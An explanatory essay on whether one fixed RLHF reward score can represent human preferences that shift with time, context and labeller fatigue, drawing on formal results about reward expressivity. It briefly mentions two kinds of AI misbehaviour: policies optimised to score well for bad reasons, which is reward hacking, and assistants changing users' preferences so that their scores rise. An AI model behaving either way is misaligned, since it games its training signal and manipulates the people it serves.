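# Whether a single reward score can represent human preferences that change over time and context

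## How comparisons become one fixed score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgments of their replies. Labellers mark which of two replies they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these comparisons so that it gives each reply to a prompt a single number, or scalar. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, and reinforcement learning against automatic checks, which suits mathematics and code. RLHF is used where no such check exists, such as for judging which of two poems is better, how warm a reply should sound, or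 how long it should be.

A reward model always gives the same score to the same reply to a given prompt. The people whose comparisons train it are less consistent, because they tire during a session, their tastes change over the years, and they want different answers at work and at home. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced the idea of a fixed score to the fields RLHF took it from and asked whether it is still valid when applied to human preferences.

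### The fixed reward function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions. Its standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define one by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to a restriction on $P$: the next state depends on the present state and action, and the route by which the process arrived there makes no difference. The reward function has the form

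$$R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R},$$

which means one real number for each pair of state and action. The program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible.

Lambert's textbook illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. This reward is stationary, meaning that the function doesn't change over time. A room at 69°F earns 1 today and 1 next winter, so the thermostat can learn from thousands of trials with the same target. But if the household came to prefer 66°F, the thermostat would still earn full reward for keeping the room near 70°F.

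Control engineers were using functions of this kind earlier, under the name of costs. A cost is a formula an engineer writes down, such as the distance from a target or the energy a machine uses, and it often has a known best value. Lambert points out in an early essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, that multiplying a cost by minus one turns it into a reward. The word "reward" came from psychology experiments on how animals repeat actions that have benefited them. In reinforcement learning, it came to mean a signal that a game or other environment returns.

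People's preferences take the form of comparisons between options. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert traces the idea that a single scale could represent them from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* of 1931. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1947 later gave conditions under which such a scale exists. RLHF builds on this work by using measured preferences where the mathematics calls for a reward. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert objects that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that developers who treat them as interchangeable use reinforcement learning's optimisers without its guarantees. Those guarantees assume a single reward function that somebody can write down.

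### From two replies to a score

The best-documented early training recipe is for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT followed. Lambert gives the approximate amounts of data as 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

One of the textbook's prompts is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" A labeller compares two replies, a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room and a full page of lists with headings, and marks the one she prefers. On some interfaces, she also rates how strongly she prefers it (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but developers usually reduce her answer to a chosen reply and a rejected one.

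To get from marks to numbers, they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves that chance unchanged, so a score of 1.4 only has meaning relative to another reply's score.

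Developers then choose the network's parameters so as to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising, summed over all pairs, the loss

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right).$$

(Lambert and colleagues print it with the two scores swapped, which would train the network to favour the rejected reply; the textbook has the right form.)

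Suppose the network currently scores the page of lists 1.4 and the single sentence 0.6. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69 percent chance that the labeller picks the lists. The loss is 0.37 if she does and 1.17 if she picks the sentence. Each score then moves by the step size times the probability the model had given to the opposite label, which is 0.31 if she picks the lists and 0.69 if she picks the sentence. With a step size of 0.1, applied directly to the scores for simplicity, picking the lists changes the scores to 1.43 and 0.57 and raises the predicted chance of picking the lists to 70 percent. Picking the sentence changes them to 1.33 and 0.67 and lowers that chance to 66 percent. In a real network, the step changes shared weights, so the scores of many other replies move too.

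Suppose the same labeller picks the lists in the morning and the sentence in the afternoon. The loss over those two labels is smallest when the scores are equal, as it would be if coin tosses had produced the same labels. Bradley-Terry allows for inconsistent choices because it predicts odds, but it can't represent a pattern in the inconsistency. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard practice treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference function, even though the datasets often include timestamps. The reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the reply, so it can't account for hidden context that may have affected the labeller's judgment, such as the hour, her identity or the forty comparisons she had just finished.

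In the last stage the language model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term measures how far the distribution of replies has moved from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without this brake the optimiser tends to find text that scores well for bad reasons.

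The whole reply counts as one action, whatever its length. The thermostat's action changes the next temperature it measures, whereas a reply ends the episode, and the next prompt comes from a dataset. Researchers call this simpler problem a contextual bandit, in which the system observes a situation, acts once and collects a reward. The standard objective therefore cannot account for how a reply affects its reader afterwards. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert and colleagues think their questions apply to those methods too.

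### The argument that preferences do not fit

Lambert and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning grew up in settings where the same state and action always return the same reward. People's preferences, however, drift with experience. A reward model maps only the text on the screen to a number, though things outside the text also influence the choice. Their example is a labeller working through many comparisons in a row. Her preferences may shift as she goes, but training treats each label as independent of the earlier ones. The loss above is a sum over pairs, so reordering the comparisons leaves it unchanged. They conclude that the fit at best compresses an environment with many rewards into one function. In an essay on Interconnects, Lambert compares this to learning a reward in a world that has several reward functions, with no label to show which one is active. The causes of shift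 he lists include mere exposure, the tendency to like what one meets often, and hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to a baseline after a change.

The 2023 paper distinguishes assumptions, which some academic literature supports, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them. Its "Presumption 2" is that a reward function remains a good training target even though users' preferences shift with time and context. Lambert and colleagues raise questions about this presumption but run no experiments to answer them. They ask how repetitive labelling changes a labeller's preferences, and whether preferences that professionals record at work carry over to ordinary users. Lambert still lists both questions as open in the September 2026 edition.

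So one fixed score can't exactly represent preferences that change, but the argument doesn't establish how large the error is. If fatigue lowers a labeller's chance of picking the lists from 69 percent to 67, one score is still a fair summary of her preferences, but if her chance falls to 30 percent, a score in between is inaccurate both when she is rested and when she is tired.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. The 2023 wording has many rewards going into one function, while the current wording in Lambert's chapter on preferences has a landscape of many dimensions going into one scalar. These are separate complaints. A function could take the date and the reader's situation as inputs and still return a single number, and a reward model could return separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and tone that never change over time. Evidence of drift bears directly only on whether the function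 may ignore time and context, not on whether its output may be one number.

### Kinds of change, and senses of "faithful"

"Drift" covers several things that have different causes and would need different remedies.

Session drift is change in one labeller's judgments within or between labelling sessions. After two hours of reading, for example, she might choose a one-sentence answer over a list because she is tired of reading lists. Kaufmann and colleagues, drawing on survey research, note that the order of questions can matter because people get better at the task, put in less effort, or actually change their preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. That advice is sensible for fatigue, but less obviously right for a labeller who has learned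 something during the day, since an audit might pull her back to her earlier, worse judgments.

Long-term drift is change over months or years in what a person or a population prefers. A reader who admired pages of lists in 2023 may be sick of them by 2026. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the extreme example of fitting a reward function to the same person twice, eighty years apart. Lambert says a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, so little long-term drift is likely within one such dataset. Preferences are more likely to differ between the labellers and the people who use the model later.

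A person's preferences can vary with context even if they don't change over time. A woman might want a one-sentence answer at three in the morning and a full page on a Sunday when she is planning her week, and she would make the same choice again in each situation. If the prompt does not mention the time, a reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

Induced change occurs when an AI system changes people's preferences and they then judge the same system by those new preferences. If assistants answer everything in lists, readers may come to like lists just from seeing them often, and the next batch of labels will favour lists. A developer who looked only at the rising scores would conclude that the assistants had improved.

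A reward model can also change without any change in people's preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an RLHF agent's training environment as non-stationary because developers keep updating the reward model while the agent learns from it. This would be true even if the labeller's preferences never changed. Meta's Llama 2 went through fourteen rounds of data collection. Lambert explains that developers usually run new rounds because comparisons are more useful when they cover replies the current model writes. The new labels may reflect changed preferences as a side effect. If a developer freezes a reward model for a year and users change their minds during that time, its scores will not reflect the change.

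Much disagreement about whether a score is faithful to human preferences comes from using "faithful" in three senses. A score may match one person's preference at one time and in one context. It may predict the pooled labels, which is what the loss measures. Or it may be a target that people endorse, meaning that they are content with the model that results from training on it. If half the labellers always want the lists and half always want the sentence, equal scores predict the pooled labels perfectly but match no individual's preference. A score that predicted every label, including those given by tired labellers, might still be a target that the labellers would reject.

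Developers mostly publish figures on the pooled labels. According to Lambert and colleagues, reward models in the early papers agreed with people roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues report that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so a good reward model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement comes from fixed differences of taste rather than carelessness or changing preferences.

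Some would keep the single score and add inputs, since a fixed function that receives the time and the context can describe a person who changes. Critics of the fixed score reply that reward models in use lack those inputs, and that pooling shifting labels without them destroys information that more data of the same kind will not restore. Others take a more practical approach and accept a score that ignores time, but refit it on fresh labels often enough to keep it current. Some doubt that labellers have stable preferences to record; *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places labels on a range from firm preferences down to answers with no preference behind them. Others ask which of a person's successive preferences ought to count, a question that better measurement cannot settle. And some want to see whether training on one fixed score makes models measurably worse before they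 worry about these problems.

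## The view that one number is enough if time and context are inputs

Suppose someone always prefers short replies on weekdays and long ones at weekends. Her choices follow a fixed rule, but they look inconsistent if the labels don't record the day. A reward function that took the prompt, the reply and the day as inputs would describe her preferences exactly, and its output would still be one number.

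Defenders of a single score can say the same about any shift in judgment. If $r_{t,c}$ is the scoring function that fits a person at time $t$ in context $c$, then

$$R(x, y, t, c) = r_{t,c}(x, y)$$

is one function with one number as its output, and it never changes. The drift that worried Lambert and colleagues becomes ordinary variation across inputs, much as a reward model already gives the same reply different scores after different prompts.

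The equation is only a definition, so any dispute has to be about whether a scoring function exists for each moment or whether anyone could learn $R$ from the labels people actually give.

### Short replies on weekdays

If the day is not an input, no $r(x,y)$ fits all her labels, because her weekday labels require $r(x, \text{short}) > r(x, \text{long})$ and her weekend labels require the reverse. If she labels equally often on every day of the week and always follows her rule, five labels in seven favour the short reply. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the short reply scores $\ln(5/2) \approx 0.92$ more than the long one, which implies a 71 percent chance that she picks it on any day. The true chance is 100 percent on weekdays and zero on weekends. The average loss is 0.60 per label, and more labels of the same kind won't reduce it.

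With the day as an input, the network can score the short reply 3 points higher on weekdays and the long reply 3 points higher on weekends. It then assigns a 95 percent chance to the reply she picks, and the average loss falls to 0.05.

The language model also needs the day as an input. If it receives only the prompt, it has to follow the same policy all week, and training optimises its average reward over days. Suppose the reply she wants scores 3 and the other scores 0. Always writing short replies averages 2.1 and always writing long ones averages 0.9, so training produces short replies every day, including Sundays, even though the reward model scored Sundays correctly. A language model that receives the day can score 3 every time. Developers could add the day as a line in the prompt, as some experimenters have done with time steps.

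Extra inputs handle context dependence better than long-term drift because contexts such as weekends recur. Two months of labels include examples from about sixteen weekend days, and the next one will probably resemble them. A calendar date never recurs, so if readers are slowly tiring of lists, a reward model that takes the date as an input can fit the labels from past years, but its scores for next year are extrapolation.

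For session drift, the input would be the number of comparisons since a labeller's last break. This number recurs, and a developer could work it out from timestamps. But the people who use the finished model have done no comparisons, so the developer would have to pick a value for that input, presumably the one for a rested labeller. That means deciding which of the labeller's judgments to trust, although in this case few people would object.

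### The reward hypothesis

The idea that a suitable score always exists is older than RLHF. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, made the larger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. The reward hypothesis is the relevant claim for representing a person's preferences, because it concerns what a reward can express rather than where intelligence comes from.

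*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which goals satisfy the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because actions have uncertain results, the preference also has to cover lotteries, in which chance picks the history.

The argument begins with the four axioms behind the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C. Bowling and colleagues use fruit and chocolate to illustrate the other two axioms. Suppose she prefers an apple to a banana. Independence requires that she also prefer a coin toss that gives her an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally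 weighted toss with a banana in place of the apple. Now suppose she ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last. Continuity requires that, for some weighting of the coin, she is indifferent between tossing it for the apple or chocolate and taking the banana.

The continuity axiom lets us assign numbers to her preferences. If the apple is worth 1 and the chocolate 0, and she is indifferent between the banana and a coin toss with a 70 percent chance of the apple and a 30 percent chance of the chocolate, then the banana is worth 0.7. By the theorem, a person satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

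Rewards then follow almost for free. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ as the utility it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards sum to the utility of the whole history (with the empty history set at zero), so maximising their expected total satisfies the person's preferences. This result is the best formal support for the view. If a person meets four conditions, none of which requires her tastes to stay the same over time, one number per step can capture all her preferences, provided that the reward function receives the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues add that a learner with limited memory might be unable to compute this function.

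### A fifth axiom, about time

Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by the lottery $A$. For every step there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A,$$

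where $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and $\sim$ means indifference. With $\gamma(t) = 1$ this describes a fair coin that decides between two histories, one of which has the extra step $t$ put in front of it. The person must not care which one. She has the same chance of going through $t$ either way, and the axiom forbids her to mind that it delays the better history.

More generally, the axiom means that putting $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the gap in utility between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever the futures are. If $B$ is the empty history, with utility zero, the formula reduces to

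$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A),$$

with $r(t)$ standing for the utility of the step alone. This is the discounted sum of reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove the converse too. Under their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Under the new axiom, an earlier step can't reverse the ranking of what comes later, because shrinking the gap between two options doesn't change which one ranks higher. A reader might like lists when she is fresh but prefer a single sentence after ten pages of them. If the state contains only the current prompt, her preferences violate the axiom.

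Dislike of risk can also violate it. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose it values a plan at the mean total reward minus a penalty times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is above 2, the second plan is better, but the agent can only carry it out if it remembers the first reward.

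They fix this by including the payment in the state. They also consider a designer who observes more than the learner and computes rewards from those observations. The theorem then applies to the designer's observations, so a reward may depend on the day of the week. But as the weekday example showed, a learner that doesn't receive the day can't make full use of such a reward.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

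An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), examines how much a Markov reward can express when the state is not enlarged. It considers a designer who must convey a task to a learner through rewards alone. The designer may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

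One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Going north for ever is acceptable, and so is going east for ever. But a Markov reward for stepping east from a given square can't depend on whether the robot arrived there by stepping east.

A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Translated into replies, a reader wants one list and one plain sentence a day and doesn't mind the order. Let a Markov reward give $m_L$ and $m_S$ for a list and a sentence in the morning, and $e_L$ and $e_S$ in the evening. Then

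$$(m_L + e_S) + (m_S + e_L) = (m_L + e_L) + (m_S + e_S).$$

The two plans on the left are the acceptable ones. If both have the highest value, the two on the right must have it too, so the reward can't distinguish variety from repetition. Discounting the evening doesn't help, since it only rescales $e_L$ and $e_S$. Adding the morning's format as an input to the evening's reward function solves the problem, because the function can then assign 1 to the other format and 0 to the same one. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel's group later removed this counterexample with a simple construction of the state.

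Inexpressible tasks also occur outside hand-built cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, in batches of 200, for small environments, most with four states and three actions. They tested each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because random policies don't represent what people want, these figures don't estimate how often human preferences would be inexpressible. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) rightly notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but not necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible.

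This problem affects an RLHF reward model less than the word "Markov" suggests, because the model scores the whole reply at once and the prompt in a conversation usually includes the earlier turns. But the model has no information from outside the conversation, such as the list the user read elsewhere that morning.

### Work and play

A person can also have several objectives that discount the future differently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example about procrastination, in which an agent either works or plays each day. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives 3.00 for always working, 1.00 for always playing, and 3.20 for playing once and then always working.

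So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the plans Pitis compares.

A day of play $t$ days ahead adds $0.5 \times 0.5^t$, and a day of work adds $0.3 \times 0.9^t$. Play adds more today (0.5 against 0.3), but work adds more tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25), and its relative lead keeps growing after that. The weight of work relative to play rises as $(0.9/0.5)^t = 1.8^t$, which is about 19 after five days and 357 after ten. A reward with fixed weights ranks work and play the same way every day, so it can't lead the agent to play once and then stop. The combined reward has to depend on time or on what the agent has already done.

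Pitis proves this in general. He assumes that each objective, and the combination, satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. He also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that the ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same today as it will be tomorrow. Finally, he assumes that two plans that are equally good on every objective are equally good on the combination. The combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with constant weights, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. For the same sum to hold one time step later, the combined discount factor must equal the discount factor of each objective, which is impossible if those factors differ.

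Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history, multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. In the example, this produces exactly the ratio $1.8^t$. He concludes that turning several objectives into a scalar is generally insufficient, but his own solution still returns one number, using weights that are no longer constant.

A reward with a constant discount factor cannot always represent preferences, even when there is only one objective. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes a walker who follows one of three paths along a cliff and can jump down but never climb back. The low path has a value of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the various ways of jumping down also have values. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that reproduce the best plans give the high path a value of −30 and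 the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Every other constant factor below 1 also reverses it. A discount that varies with the state and the action can represent these preferences.

Another difficulty is that an agent with Pitis's history-dependent weights follows the first day's plan forever, even if preferences change. Pitis considers this a poor way to treat preferences that really change, since the present generation shouldn't be stuck with its ancestors' wishes. He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which older preferences gradually lose influence at a rate set by a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

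In his example, the agent's taste shifts over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. With $\eta = 0$ it follows its current taste, playing for five steps and then every tenth step, which scores 2.635 by its initial taste. With $\eta = 0.9$ it plays once, works for fourteen steps and then plays occasionally, which scores 3.105. With $\eta = 1$ it gets the full 3.200 and never adopts the new taste. Choosing $\eta$ means choosing how much weight to give the agent's earlier preferences, and no additional input to the reward determines that weight.

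### The cost of more inputs

Adding history to the state is a sound answer to most of these counterexamples. Pitis's version adds only one number per objective, because he knows the discount factors and can derive the right summary of the past from them. Without such a summary, the reward has to depend on general histories, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn such rewards, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

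Adding history and context as inputs multiplies the cases a reward model must learn. If a developer records only whether each of a labeller's last forty choices was the longer reply, there are $2^{40}$ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion, while InstructGPT's reward model had comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Ten yes-or-no facts about the reader's situation make 1,024 combinations, which leaves about 32 of those prompts for each. A neural network applies what it learns from one combination to others, so it needs less data than these counts suggest, but how much less depends on how regular people's preferences are.

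Pitis's 2019 paper describes a way to shrink the problem in principle by merging any two histories that end in the same state and leave the person with the same preferences about the future. Even then, he notes, a finite set of original states may produce uncountably many merged states. In practice, someone has to find a short description that captures what matters, such as the day of the week. It is much harder to say what that description would be for a taste that grew from years of reading assistants' replies. Researchers have trained reward models that take a written context as an input, which at least avoids listing every situation in advance.

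### Goals that resist ranking

Adding time and context as inputs helps little when a person's preferences are incomplete at a single moment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises this problem, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable. Some experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may be incommensurable, meaning that they share no common measure. Completeness requires that a person either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them, and having no preference is different from being indifferent.

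Indifference and incomparability would produce different labels. Suppose a labeller must choose between a kind reply and a frank one to someone who has shared a bad poem. She can't rank kindness against frankness, so she picks each half the time, and Bradley-Terry gives the replies equal scores. If someone then improves the kind reply slightly and she prefers the new version to the original 80 percent of the time, its score must be 1.39 higher. The model then predicts that she will also prefer it to the frank reply 80 percent of the time. That is reasonable if she was merely indifferent, but if the original replies were incomparable for her, she may still split her choices evenly between the improved reply and the frank one. No three scores can produce that pattern. Adding the date as an input wouldn't help, because she could make all three comparisons on the same afternoon.

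Context resolves some of these cases. In Chang's example, a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can be greater in length or mass. Similarly, if the labeller knows that the poet is a nervous beginner, she may easily prefer the kind reply.

Bowling and colleagues show that goals that maximise one quantity subject to a constraint on another can violate independence and continuity. An autonomous taxi, for example, might have to save time while staying above some level of safety. If every plan that meets the limit ranks above every plan that breaks it, there may be no break-even gamble from which to derive a number. Some researchers prefer to give up the axioms and use several numbers. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more than scalar ones. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on a single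 number in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their reply to Silver's group. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan more mildly recommend keeping scalar rewards in use while staying aware of what the five axioms exclude and open to other ways of describing goals. This disagreement is about whether a single number is enough, and has very little to do with preferences changing over time.

### From existence to learning

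Psychologists have shown many times that people's choices violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour used to pursue it, and that their theorem covers goals that someone can express rationally. This reply succeeds as a defence of the theorem, but it supports RLHF less because the labels used in RLHF are a form of behaviour.

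Under the theorem's conditions, a reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for constructing it, which shows what information is needed. The procedure sorts the possible steps from worst to best, then places each one on the scale through a series of questions about gambles. For example, a person might choose between having an outcome for certain and taking a 70 percent chance of the best outcome with a 30 percent chance of the worst. The next question raises or lowers the odds depending on the answer. This is quick for a handful of outcomes, but with language the outcomes include every reply a model could write. Labellers also don't answer questions about gambles, since they only pick one of two replies.

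The Bradley-Terry model bases the scale of its scores on how consistently people choose. Suppose a labeller prefers a reply without a typo to the same reply with a typo 99 times in 100. The two scores then differ by 4.6 points. If she prefers a page of lists to a single sentence 69 times in 100, those scores differ by 0.8. An optimiser that maximises the expected score will treat the typo as almost six times as important as the format, although she might gladly accept a typo to get the format she wants. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility would measure that trade-off directly, but scores from ordinary labels measure it only if people choose more consistently when they care more.

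Preference data contain no comparisons between contexts. Pitis observed in 2019 that an agent only chooses between futures that start from its current state, so he had to imagine a choice made behind a veil of ignorance to compare futures that start from different states. Labellers are in the same position. On Sunday, our reader compares two replies by how well they suit her that day, and nobody asks her whether a good long reply on Sunday is better than a good short one on Monday. Adding 5 to every Sunday score would not change any predicted choice, so the data can't determine that constant. This is harmless when the extra input is the day of the week, which an assistant can't change. If the input is the reader's mood or taste, the assistant may be able to change it, and the undetermined constant then decides whether changing her raises the assistant's score. Even a complete record of her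 mental state would not settle which state's standard to judge by.

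## The view that one fixed score discards too much

Preference datasets rarely record whether a labeller was fresh or tired, so developers train on labels from both states together. Critics of the fixed score object to this pooling, but its harm depends on how the labeller's judgments change when she is tired.

### Averaging over states

Suppose a labeller prefers reply A to reply B 90 percent of the time when she is fresh and 20 percent of the time when she is tired. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is 2.20 higher than B's when she is fresh and 1.39 lower when she is tired. The reward model's input doesn't include whether she is tired, so it has to use one score difference $d$ for both cases.

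*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out the general case. If a share $w_s$ of the labels comes from state $s$, in which she prefers A with probability $p_s$, then A wins a share

$$\bar p = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

of all the comparisons. The average loss per label is

$$-\bar p\,\ln \sigma(d) - (1-\bar p)\,\ln\left(1-\sigma(d)\right),$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ is the predicted chance that she picks A. The slope of this loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - \bar p$, so the loss is smallest when the predicted chance equals $\bar p$. The probabilities for the separate states affect the fit only through their average.

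| Share of labels from the fresh state | Share of labels for A | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.41 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The ranking reverses when labels she gives while fresh make up less than three sevenths of the data (about 43 percent). Her preferences in each state are the same in every row, so a labelling company could reverse the ranking just by lengthening its shifts. With half the labels from each state, the predicted 55 percent is wrong by 35 percentage points in both states.

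The fitted gap also differs from the average of the two true gaps. With 40 percent fresh labels, that average is 0.05 in A's favour, but A wins only 48 percent of the comparisons and the fitted gap is −0.08. The two differ because strong preferences count for less in the pooled labels than their size suggests. A gap of 2 already gives an 88 percent chance of winning, and doubling it to 4 raises that chance only to 98 percent.

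Small gaps in score can greatly change what a model writes after reinforcement learning. Under the standard objective, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A over B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is A's score minus B's. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy trained on the half-and-half schedule writes A 88 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the schedule with 30 percent fresh labels.

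More labels give a more precise estimate of $\bar p$, but they don't move $\bar p$ towards her preferences in either state. *Rater State Bias* distinguishes this problem from that of labellers whose judgments shift together because they share working conditions. In its example, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and give one label each, and the labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1. They provide about as much information as 48 independent labellers. The correlation makes the estimate less certain but doesn't change the average shift.

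The paper illustrates the shift with a hypothetical case in which 20 percent of labels come from strained labellers, who favour some kind of reply by an extra 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 percent in favour of that kind of reply, which is a score gap of 0.12. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, that gap more than triples the odds of the favoured reply. These values are not measurements, and how far real labellers shift is an empirical question.

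### Shifts that do no harm

Some changes in a labeller's state don't affect how she ranks replies. If tiredness makes every reply seem two points worse to her, she still makes the same choices, because they depend only on the difference between two scores. This gives pairwise labels an advantage over star ratings. If she gave A a star rating while rested and B one while tired, only B would lose the two points.

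A labeller who merely becomes less consistent also does little damage. Suppose tiredness shrinks all her gaps to a quarter of their size, so that she picks A over B 63 percent of the time instead of 90. If she gives half her answers while tired, the pooled share is 77 percent and the fitted gap is 1.19, which is smaller than 2.20 but has the same sign. The sign also stays the same if she answers some questions by tossing a coin, since the tosses pull every share towards 50 percent without taking it past 50.

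Less consistent ratings can still distort trade-offs. If tiredness makes a rater less consistent when judging accuracy but not tone, the pooled scores will give accuracy too little weight relative to tone, even though every pair that differs only in accuracy stays in the right order.

Pooling a reader's ratings does the most harm when her state changes which kind of reply she prefers. These shifts can cancel out if they are independent and equally likely in either direction. Tiredness probably shifts preferences mostly one way, because a tired reader has more reason to favour short replies than long ones.

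### A cycle

The reward model at least predicts the pooled labels correctly when there are only two replies, but it may not when there are three. Suppose a reader can have a page of lists (A), a single sentence (B) or a worked example (C). She ranks them ABC at her desk, BCA on the train and CAB at night. She labels equally often in each setting and always follows her ranking.

Suppose a user prefers response A to B at her desk and at night, B to C at her desk and on the train, and C to A on the train and at night. Each preference holds in two of the three contexts. To reproduce these majority preferences, a reward model would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use a cycle like this to argue against reward models altogether.

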